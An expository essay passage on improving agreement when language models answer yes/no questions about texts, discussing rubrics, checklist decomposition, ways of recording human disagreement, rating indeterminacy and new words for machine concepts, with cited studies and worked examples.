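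A model can also learn the wrong rule from examples. If every yes example mentions a room and every no example is about a conversation, a model can get them all right by looking for rooms. It will then wrongly answer no to "snow on both sides of the road" and yes to "we met in the kitchen". The asker can reduce this risk by choosing pairs of examples that share a topic but have different answers, and by testing the rubric on new texts where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

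Adding more rules doesn't always help. Across 115 ritual features, Goodall and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly lower for features with longer descriptions. The descriptions may not have caused the errors, since researchers probably write more about features that are hard to recognise. A fuller codebook improved accuracy in tests by He, Brandt and colleagues, so length alone isn't the problem. But a long rubric contains more exceptions that a model can miss, so it helps to check that each new rule changes the answers it was meant to change.

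*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives three reasons why a model's answer may differ from a reference label. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the rubric may not state the relevant distinction, or the label may be ambiguous or inconsistent with the rubric. Only the second problem calls for a new rule. If the asker adds a rule every time an answer looks wrong, the rubric may get longer without becoming clearer.

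### Agreement on a different question

Changing a question only to increase agreement can make it easy to answer but no longer useful for finding out what the asker wanted to know. For example, "Does the text contain the word 'room'?" would produce almost perfect agreement, but it is a poor substitute for a question about physical settings.

This happened to one of the rules that He, Nadeem and colleagues revised. In another version of their method, they showed a model a few difficult conversations and asked it for clearer wording. The model turned the rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes safe behaviour. It is much easier to judge whether a reply contains a song than whether it reduces risks to humanity. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and their average score implies that six thought the meaning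 had changed significantly and one was unsure.

The researchers' penalty for changing many characters offers only limited protection, because adding "not" after "must" reverses a rule but changes only four characters, counting the space. Human reviewers are a better check, but they can miss a change that affects only unusual cases. A majority accepted the revision about torture, for example. The asker can also label a set of texts, including some doubtful ones, before writing the rubric, then compare those labels with the answers after each revision. If the answers to clear cases change, the question's meaning has probably changed too.

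*What is a protest anyway?* uses simulations to show that when a codebook leaves out part of the intended definition, a more accurate model gives estimates that vary less but are still wrong on average. For example, if a researcher wants to study peaceful protests but forgets to exclude violent ones from the codebook, a model that follows it perfectly will include the violent protests.

Even a rubric that captures exactly what the asker meant can make models disagree more with a reader who sees only the original question. Suppose 100 of 1,000 snippets name a place without describing it, and everyone agrees about the rest. Without a rubric, two models each answer yes to a random half of the 100, so they disagree with each other on about 50. A reader who would answer yes to 80 of the 100 also disagrees with each model on about 50. If the asker then gives both models the rubric and they answer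 no to all 100, they agree with each other completely but disagree with the reader on 80.

The reader therefore needs the rubric as well, in a form that people can use. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that models produced better labels with codebooks revised by language models, with experts advising on selected points, than with a codebook that experts had spent months revising. It also warns that a codebook optimised for models may be harder for people to read. If so, an asker may need to write a shorter version for readers and test whether it leads them to the same answers. At a minimum, the label beside a brain map should reflect the most important rule. For this dimension, "Gives a perceivable detail of a place" would be more accurate than "describes a physical setting", because it shows that naming a kitchen isn't enough.

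## Splitting a broad question into narrower ones

An asker can replace a broad question with several narrower ones, each about one thing an answerer can point to in the text. A rubric instead keeps the broad question and adds criteria for answering it. Researchers call the splitting decomposition, and the resulting list of yes/no questions is a checklist.

### "Is the text persuasive?"

Suppose the question is "Is the text persuasive?" and the text is "You should get a flu jab, because my neighbour skipped hers and spent a week in bed." One person may say yes because the text is an attempt to change someone's mind, while another may say no because one neighbour's illness is weak evidence. "Persuasive" can describe the attempt or its success, and success is a matter of degree.

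An asker could replace the question with these five:

1. Does the text recommend an action or a belief?
2. Does it give a reason for the recommendation?
3. Does it cite a figure or a named source?
4. Does it mention an objection?
5. Does it address the reader as "you"?

Both people would probably answer yes to the first, second and fifth questions and no to the fourth. They might still disagree about the third, because "a week" is a figure of sorts, though probably not the kind the asker had in mind. But they can now see what they disagree about, which they could not have learned from answering yes and no to the original question.

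The asker can keep the five answers as separate coordinates or combine them by a stated rule. If the third answer is no, the text has three yeses. It is then unpersuasive under a rule that requires all five, persuasive under a rule that requires at least three, and scores 0.6 if the score is the share of yeses. Using the share is common. For example, *Prosa* (2026) describes a benchmark that splits an instruction into pass/fail requirements and scores a reply by the share it meets.

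### Do checklists raise agreement?

The best-known evidence comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which used news summaries and conversational replies that people had already rated for qualities such as fluency. The researchers chose the components of each quality themselves, because language models tended to mix up qualities such as coherence and fluency. They then wrote a few yes-or-no questions for each quality. GPT-4o added variations and more detailed questions, then filtered the list, leaving 20 to 35 questions per quality. A text's score was the share of questions answered "yes".

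The researchers compared this with G-Eval, an earlier method in which a model gives one rating for each quality. The table shows Fleiss' kappa among all 12 models they tested, and among the three large and three small open models. As a control, the researchers also converted the ratings to yes or no.

| Texts and models | Ratings | Ratings converted to yes/no | Checklist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
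| Summaries, all models | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, large models | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Summaries, small models | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Replies, all models | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Replies, large models | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Replies, small models | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Checklists helped in most rows, but more than half of the large models' gain on the summaries came from the yes/no format alone. The last column also measures something different from the other two. Its kappas must describe the answers to individual questions, because kappa needs categories and a checklist score is a proportion. As with the 38 questions in the dementia study, a single kappa for the whole list can hide questions on which answerers agree little.

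Three people also answered the checklist's relevance questions for 100 summaries, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.53. The large models reached 0.88 with each other on relevance over the whole dataset. When Lee and colleagues pooled the three people with the three large models, kappa was 0.49. If the models agreed as closely on these 100 summaries as they did overall, kappa between a person and a model was only about 0.35. The checklist seems to have given the models a common standard that people only partly shared. Still, the checklist scores correlated somewhat better with people's original ratings of the summaries than G-Eval's did, averaging 0.48 instead of 0.40.

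Later results are mixed. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight models with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six ways. They applied a checklist only where a model's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models picked the better of two replies, and in none when they scored single replies.

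Just listing narrower criteria may not help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, score texts using either the original guidelines or the same guidelines rearranged as a list. With the list, Krippendorff's alpha fell slightly on two datasets, from 0.58 to 0.56 and from 0.38 to 0.36, and barely changed on a third. The models still gave a single score after reading the list, whereas Lee and colleagues collected an answer to every question.

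Han and Kim then had a model rewrite the criteria that had caused the most disagreement. On the news summaries, alpha rose to 0.65, but the models' scores came no closer to those of experts. The rewriting used no human answers, so it could narrow a criterion to one reading without any evidence that the experts shared that reading.

Splitting can also reduce accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judging an answer as a whole with judging its parts separately. Judging the whole answer was more accurate for all four models on two datasets, by up to 15.5 percentage points, but judging the parts was at least as accurate for all four on a third. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a possible reason. When a task requires completeness, a model that checks one piece at a time can overlook what is missing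 from the whole.

### When five questions are worse than one

Suppose two answerers agree on each of five narrow questions 97% of the time, and a disagreement on one makes a disagreement on another no more likely. They agree on all five for

$$0.97^5\approx 0.86$$

of the texts. If they agreed on the broad question 90% of the time, the five questions have made them less likely to describe a text identically. To break even, they would need to agree on each narrow question about 97.9% of the time.

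Agreement on real checklists is often lower than that. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes/no items. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts. At these rates, two raters answering five independent questions would give the same five answers for about 57% and 30% of texts, respectively.

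In the example, answerers disagree 3% of the time on the question about objections, compared with 10% on the broad question, so a reader who uses only the objections column faces less disagreement. If the asker combines the answers to the narrower questions, the effect on disagreement depends on the rule for combining them and on how close a text is to the cutoff. Suppose answerer B disagrees with answerer A on each question 3% of the time, whichever answer A gave. The table shows how often B's combined answers give the opposite result from A's.

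| A's number of yeses | Rule: all five | Rule: at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.1% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 8.2% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 0.5% |
| 0 | almost 0% | 0.03% |

Under the strict rule, a text that had passed fails if even one answer changes, so the disagreement falls mostly on the texts A would call persuasive. This may help explain why Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, that conservative ways of combining scores tended to lower agreement between people and models, as did more complex rubrics.

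The majority rule works very well when nearly all of a text's answers are the same, because a few changed answers can't alter the result, but much less well for close cases. At the 89.3% agreement in the study above, B would reach the opposite result for about 24% of texts with two or three yeses.

Disagreements may not be independent, though. People who form a good impression of one quality tend to rate other qualities more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. Researchers have reported related effects in language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has models judge one criterion at a time in its main tests. Lee and colleagues instead asked several questions in each prompt to save money, after a pilot test showed no noticeable difference in performance.

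If all the disagreements fell on the same 3% of texts, the majority rule could not cancel any of them out. For a text with five yeses, the chance of an opposite result would rise from 0.03% to 3%.

A combined score can also hide disagreement. If A says yes to the first three of five questions and B says yes to the last three, both score three, although they agree on only one question. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marking students' written answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. They often agreed more about the sum of the criteria than about the individual ones. The sum may be good enough for a mark, but agreement on it doesn't show that the markers interpreted each criterion the same way.

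### How many are enough?

The original vagueness can return when we combine the answers to the narrower questions. People who agree on all five answers for every text may still disagree about how many yeses make a text persuasive. If the answerer requires three and the reader assumes four, they will disagree about every text with exactly three yeses.

A longer checklist makes the problem more like the sorites paradox, in which no single grain turns a pile of sand into a heap. With 25 questions, it is hard to believe that a text becomes persuasive at the thirteenth yes and not the twelfth. The asker can still set the cutoff at thirteen, as with any other vague term, but should then state the rule in the label, for example "at least 13 of these 25 features".

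Reporting the share of yes answers only postpones choosing a cutoff until someone has to decide what a share of 0.6 means. The share also weights every question equally. In the example, addressing the reader as "you" counts as much as giving a reason, which few people would accept as an account of persuasion.

Researchers can learn the weights from human judgements. Lee and colleagues tried this with a fifth of the summaries, but the learned weights improved the correlation with people's ratings for only two of the 12 models. AnalyticScore, the exam-marking system from Kim and colleagues, learns cutoffs as well as weights from people's marks. An answer's total $\eta$ earns mark $j$ if

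$$\theta_j\le\eta<\theta_{j+1},$$

where the $\theta$ values are the learned cutoffs. This gives a definite answer to "how many are enough?", but the answer depends on the people who gave the marks. Stricter markers would have produced different cutoffs from the same labels.

### Questions arranged from general to specific

A list of very narrow questions can become too long to read. In November 2026, Oda and colleagues proposed a hierarchy that lets a reader replace specific questions with more general ones. They built it in three steps:

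1. They sorted 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and divided each cluster into five, then repeated the division twice. This produced four levels, with 200 clusters at the second, 1,000 at the third and 4,996 at the fourth.
2. At each level, GPT-4o-mini wrote questions that separated a cluster from the others, as in CQG-MBQA. Because the larger clusters cover more varied material, the researchers showed the model more texts at the general levels.
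3. They linked each question to a "parent" from the larger cluster that contained its own. GPT-4o-mini turned the questions into statements, and another language model estimated how likely the specific statement was to entail each general one. The most likely candidate became the parent.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The text cites a figure about vaccines" entails "The text mentions vaccines", but not vice versa. The researchers counted one question as entailing another when the estimated probability was above 50%. For many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions entailed their general ones, while few general questions entailed the specific ones. The questions therefore mostly become more specific at lower levels.

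But for those pairs of levels, up to a third of the links failed the test. The test was also lenient, because the same model chose the parents and judged the entailments. Third-level clusters have only three or four questions on average, so a specific question sometimes has no suitable parent, and the method links it to the best one available anyway.

The levels differ in how well they perform. This table gives average scores on three tasks, where higher is better.

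| Level | Questions | Similarity of sentences | Grouping texts by topic | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |

Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise. It has a quarter as many questions as the fourth and does almost as well on sentence similarity, though it scores over four points lower on search. Part of the specific questions' advantage comes from there being more of them. When they used the same number of questions from each level on sentence similarity, the general questions did about as well as the specific ones or better, depending on the threshold for a yes answer.

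The system can also compare texts at the fourth level but display the parents from the third. This shortens the list without lowering the scores, because the comparison still uses the specific answers. The reader sees a summary of the reasons for a match and loses some of the detail.

For the search query about low blood pressure and the passage that answers it, two of the shared questions were "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" and "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" The system replaced both with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A history lesson has an educational context and an article on depression concerns a medical condition, but neither has to discuss anatomy. A reader who sees only the general question could draw a conclusion that the answers to the original two don't support.

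The system lists a general question if the two texts share a yes to any of the specific questions linked to it, without checking the answer to the general question itself. A third-level question has about four specific questions beneath it on average. If each had an independent 3% chance of a mistaken shared yes, the general question would wrongly appear about 11% of the time. A reader who doubts a general question therefore needs a way to see which specific answers put it in the list.

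### What the parts leave out

Even if people agree perfectly on the narrow questions, their answers may not capture the broad concept. Suppose a second text says, "You should get a flu jab, because the clinic has a blue door." It recommends an action, gives a reason, cites no source, mentions no objection and addresses the reader. If "a week" doesn't count as a figure, both texts get the same five answers, so any rule for combining the answers must give both texts the same result. If people find the first text more persuasive, the checklist has left out something that matters to them, in this case whether the reason is any good.

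The asker could add "Is the reason a good one?", but that question is nearly as broad as the original. Other concepts depend on how their parts work together. For example, mentioning an objection may make a text more persuasive if a strong reply follows, and less persuasive if none does. A rule that adds one point for an objection can't represent this, though a rule that scores the objection and reply together could.

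People's overall judgements may also differ from the narrower criteria officially used to define them. The guidelines for the news summaries define fluency as the absence of formatting, capitalisation and grammar errors, but Lee and colleagues report that raters often cared more about overall readability. Furuhashi and colleagues found something similar when they removed checklist items one at a time. In the checklists that had made one model's scores agree less with people's, about 40% of the items contributed to the drop, usually only slightly. Most of those items looked reasonable, though, and many matched criteria that people had written.

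Narrow questions can still be vague. One CheckEval item for natural conversation is "Is the overall message clear and easy to understand?", which is hardly narrower than many of QA-Emb's questions. Tang and colleagues describe QIME's questions as "semantically atomic", but one is about pain control in "terminally ill or cancer patients", which joins two groups.

Agreement on narrow questions, as on broad ones, depends on the texts being judged. *Autorubric* compared two models' verdicts on the output of three research systems. The models had a kappa of 0.65 for the clearly weakest system but only 0.40 for the best one, perhaps because more of the best system's answers nearly met a criterion.

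Even a fairly clear question can get a wrong answer if it contains a negative. Han and Kim describe a criterion that a reply meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They tested it on a reply that consisted entirely of questions asking for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. An asker can avoid this error by asking "Does the reply ask the user for information?" and reversing the answer.

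To check whether a checklist covers the broad concept, an asker can have several people answer both the broad question and the narrow ones. The most informative cases are pairs of texts that get the same narrow answers but different majority answers to the broad question, like the neighbour and the parrot. If there are many such pairs, the asker can look for a missing question or keep the broad one as an extra coordinate. If people agree on the narrow answers for a single text but still disagree on the broad one, they are applying different standards to the same facts, and no further question about the text will settle the disagreement.

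## Recording disagreement instead of removing it

When people still disagree about a text after the asker has written a rubric and split the question, the asker can record the disagreement by storing the share of answerers who say yes or a model's probability of a yes. The asker can also let answerers reply "unclear", or try several precise versions of the question and record yes or no only when all of them give the same answer.

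### One text, ten answers

Suppose ten people are asked whether "We were younger then" mentions time, and six say yes and four say no. A column of majority answers would contain a 1, the same value that "It was 10:30 at night" gets. With invented numbers, this is what the four methods would record instead:

| Method | "We were younger then" | "It was 10:30 at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who say yes | 0.6 | 1 |
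| A model's probability of a yes | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| "Unclear" allowed | 3 yes, 2 no, 5 unclear | 10 yes |
| All precise versions must agree | borderline | yes |

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how people split. If six out of ten say yes, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Getting within five percentage points would take about 370 people. The share of yes answers also doesn't show why people disagreed. If the asker stores each person's answers separately, someone can later check whether the same four people say no whenever a text lacks a date.

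A model's probability is much cheaper to collect, but it depends on settings such as the temperature.

Letting people answer "unclear" records information that the share leaves out. In the example, half the people recognise the fragment as doubtful, while the other half are sure of their answers but disagree with each other. The option can also turn contradictions into milder disagreements. In the Twenty Questions game that Gao and colleagues built, Gemma's answers matched the majority of human labellers 94% of the time. Only 1.1% of its answers reversed a yes or no, so nearly all the other mismatches involved an "unknown" from one side.

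However, the model in that game was instructed to use "unknown" when the paper didn't settle the question, and also when the question asked for a name or contained several questions. For a question-labelled dimension, separate codes for "the answer isn't in the text" and "the word's boundary is unclear" would help. "We were younger then" would get the second code, because no missing fact would settle whether the sentence mentions time.

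The last method in the table is a three-valued read-out. It follows supervaluationism, which treats a case as borderline when admissible sharpenings disagree about it. The asker might write three precise versions of the question:

- Does the input give a clock time or a date?
- Does it refer to a point or period in time?
- Does it contain any word that places an event in time?

The answer for "We were younger then" is no under the first version and yes under the other two, so the read-out is "borderline". If the asker had left out the first version, the read-out would have been a definite yes. Someone therefore has to decide which versions are admissible, and readers need to see the list.

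If the asker instead required the ten people to be unanimous, the result would depend on how many people took part. If 95% of the population would say yes to a text, ten people will all say yes about 60% of the time, and thirty people only about 21% of the time. Even for perfectly clear texts, occasional careless answers would make unanimity less likely as more people took part.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation pipeline that works in a similar way. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the policy's writers. Paraphrases are a weaker test than deliberately different precise versions of the policy, though, because a model that always draws the line in the same place may give the same verdict under every paraphrase.

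Researchers can apply the same idea to a finding, for example by fitting a brain map three times, once with each version of the question about time. If a region's weight is clearly positive in all three maps, the claim that its activity rises with mentions of time doesn't depend on which of these versions the reader has in mind.

### What a model's probability measures

A model can be good at judging whether a text mentions time but bad at predicting how many people would say that it does. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that picks the majority label with 100% confidence is scored as perfectly calibrated, because that label counts as correct. But anyone who read its confidence as the share of people who chose the label would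 wrongly conclude that nobody disagreed.

The researchers tested how well models with 8 to 671 billion parameters could predict how people's answers would split. The texts came from datasets on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. In one method, the model estimated what share of people would say yes. In the other, it gave the most likely human answer ten times, and the researchers counted the yeses. In 95% of 120 comparisons, asking for the share better predicted which texts people would disagree about. Counting repeated answers was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a method that improves accuracy can make the estimate of disagreement worse.

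Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers made worse predictions than comparable ordinary models on the texts that divided people most, winning 18% of the comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that these models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. But asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so the cause may be the training rather than the reasoning.

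The errors were also large in absolute terms. On the most divided texts, between a third and a half of the people held the minority view, so a constant guess of 50% would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and the prompt. The comparison is harsh because the models had no information that the researchers had selected divisive texts. Still, the models must often have predicted a clear majority where people were almost evenly split.

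Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between the variation in a model's answers and the disagreement among people in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), which tested newer but fairly small models. They had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini (2026) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24, while a much smaller model trained on human labels from the same collection reached 0.47. Each comment had only three to five human labels, so the measure of human disagreement was noisy, which probably lowered all these correlations.

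Adjusting the models' answers with human data reduced their gap from people's answers by 12–14% for three of the models. The adjustment that worked best for those three made the fourth model slightly worse. The models matched people's answers most closely for emotions with obvious verbal cues, such as gratitude, and poorly for approval, which often has to be inferred. If this carries over to yes/no questions, a model's probability would be a better guide to people's answers about mentions of time than about scepticism, the subject of QA-Emb's most heavily weighted question.

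Some stronger models are better at indicating which texts people disagree about. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that on BABE, a dataset on news bias, people agreed more on texts for which the models Luna and Sonnet 5 concentrated their probability on one label. The relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B. Even if a model's probabilities reliably ranked texts by how much people agree, a probability of 0.6 for a label wouldn't necessarily mean that 60% of people would choose it.

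A stored share should also come with a description of the group it was measured in, because there is evidence that much disagreement comes from lasting differences between individuals. A finding in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fits this evidence: models predicted disagreement better when they received the annotators' attributes and an identifier for each person.

A small model trained on human labels can be a cheap substitute for a full panel. Ni and colleagues trained small models on thousands of texts that several people had labelled. On hate speech, the best small model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with people's actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. On the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the correlation was only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model. An asker could collect ten answers for each text in a sample and train a small model to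 estimate disagreement on the other texts, but would need to check the model separately for each question.

### How a forced answer changes which model looks best

Researchers often choose the answering model that agrees best with people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this can go wrong when people and models have to pick a single answer. They call it rating indeterminacy when more than one answer is reasonable. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces the problem to both ambiguity and vagueness.

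Suppose 40 of 100 texts are clearly a yes, 40 are clearly a no, and either answer is reasonable for the other 20. When forced to choose, people say no to those 20. Model A agrees with people about which answers are reasonable, but says yes to the 20 when forced to choose. Model B considers no the only reasonable answer for the 20, and it gets five of the clear texts wrong. B matches people's forced answers on 95 texts and A on only 80. If people and models could instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, A would match people on all 100 texts and B on only 75.

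In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, using forced answers to choose a model sometimes led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the model chosen by the "tick all" method. A preprint of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives details for a task in which models judged whether summaries were fluent. When a model had to choose one answer and said a summary wasn't fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" was 10% for some models and 53% for others. One standard measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

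Those models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. The datasets are a more important limitation. They contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted both options. The results show how much could go wrong under those assumptions, and the loss in practice could be smaller.

Researchers can't work out from forced choices which answers people would have ticked if they could tick more than one. Six yeses and four noes could come from ten people who each accept only one answer, or from ten who accept both and had to pick. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, with a clear instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If the forced answers already exist, researchers can collect both forced and "tick all" answers for a small sample. In their experiments, a sample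 of 100 was almost as good as having "tick all" answers for everything.

Even when people can express doubt, the published data may not preserve it. Raters for the Civil Comments dataset could answer "hard to say" when judging whether an online comment was toxic, but Guerdan and colleagues could recover only a combined category of "not toxic or hard to say".

For a question-labelled dimension, B's column matches readers' interpretation better if they will see only 0s and 1s and would say no to the 20 doubtful texts. A is the better choice if the column records which texts are doubtful.

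### The case against settling every case

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about what people lose when a model settles borderline cases without anyone noticing. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages allude to sex. A yes or no answer hides this, but a short explanation of why the case could go either way would have given the district something to discuss.

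When researchers code interviews by theme, they argue about passages that are hard to classify and sometimes put them in a "miscellaneous" category to return to later. These passages can show that the categories need to change. If a model codes everything at once, the team may never discuss them. Later researchers may then treat the model's answers as correct, because nothing in the dataset marks the doubtful ones.

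This is also why Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to rewriting a chatbot's rules until models agree on how to apply them. They see disagreement about a rule such as "benefit humanity" as a sign that several moral positions are defensible. They think complete agreement could be worse, because it would suggest that only one reading exists.

Many uses still need a single answer. A school has to decide whether to keep a book, and a moderator has to decide whether to delete a post. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and they consider ambiguity collapse a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe. They also acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguous cases all the time. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often these harms occur.

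The reply is strong for decisions about books and posts but much weaker for interpretability, because a regression that predicts brain activity can use a share of 0.6 as easily as a 1. Anyone who needs a yes or no later can apply a cutoff to the stored shares, but nobody can recover the shares from a column of 0s and 1s.

### New words for machine concepts

These methods all keep the ordinary words of the question. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words, or neologisms. They assume that people and models have different concepts, even when the same word seems to fit both. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a name such as "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, would remind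 people that the model's concept probably differs from their own. By the same logic, a column of LLaMA-3 8B's answers about time could have the label "time$_L$".

They also trained a model to use new words. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and used examples of preferred responses to learn the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of responses, and another made them more varied. A third stood for responses the model itself would rate as good, so that people could put the word in a prompt and study the output. The results show that a model can learn a new word and respond to it when it appears in an ordinary sentence. But length is easy to measure, so we can't learn much from that word about concepts with borderline cases.

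For interpretability, people have to learn the word too. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. This is encouraging, though grandmasters have far more relevant expertise to help them learn a new chess concept than most readers have when they meet an unfamiliar label.

One objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible but think it would be as cumbersome as describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Another objection is that the gap will close as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen as models develop abilities that people lack. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's experiment on highlighted sentences gives both views some support. Newer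 models agreed with readers more than older models did, but they agreed with each other far more than with readers.

A new word avoids some ambiguity because it has no older meanings. In codebook tests by He, Brandt and colleagues, models followed definitions much better under neutral names than under familiar names with swapped meanings, which suggests that new words help models too. But a new word can still be vague. People would have to learn "time$_L$" from examples, and the examples would leave it unclear whether the word applies to other texts. Two people who had each seen a different 20 examples might disagree even about clear cases, which a lifetime of shared use settles for the ordinary word "time".

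Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that new words will be precise. Their examples of successful new words include "doomscroll", which they consider fairly precise, and "vibe", which they consider vague. They argue that words are useful partly because they leave out detail. Researchers could test whether a new name helps by showing two groups the same 20 labelled texts, with the heading "mentions time" for one group and "time$_L$" for the other, and comparing how well each group predicts the model's answers to new texts.

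### What the extra detail costs

Collecting ten answers instead of one takes a lot of work. QA-Emb's 674 questions and roughly 123,000 snippets already require about 83 million answers from a single model, so people could cover only a sample. If ten people answered the 29 selected questions for 300 snippets, they would give 87,000 answers, which would take about 120 hours at five seconds each. Letting people tick every reasonable answer may take longer still because, as Guerdan and colleagues note, they have to consider each option.

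The results are also harder to interpret. If researchers code "unclear" as 0.5, they assume that a borderline text affects the brain half as much as a text with a clear "yes". They can avoid this assumption by giving "unclear" its own column, but 29 questions then require 58 columns.

The boundary of "unclear" is also vague. In the probe example, answerers A and B contradicted each other on 20% of texts because their cutoffs for how strongly a text must refer to time were 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose A says "unclear" between 0.3 and 0.5, and B between 0.5 and 0.7. They no longer contradict each other, but their answers differ on 40% of texts, where one says "unclear" and the other says yes or no. The "unclear" option therefore removes the contradictions but makes the column less reproducible. This is consistent with the experiment by Hampton, Aina and colleagues, in which an "unsure" option made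 students no more consistent about category membership.

Recording the share of people who answer yes avoids this boundary, because each person still gives a plain yes or no. The problem returns if the asker wants to mark some texts as borderline, because someone then has to decide whether a share of 0.9 counts as borderline.

An asker can save money by starting with a few people and collecting more answers only for the texts on which they disagree. Three people are too few, because they will often agree by chance on a text that would divide a larger group evenly, and the asker would wrongly treat that text as clear. Five people would all agree on such a text only about 6% of the time.
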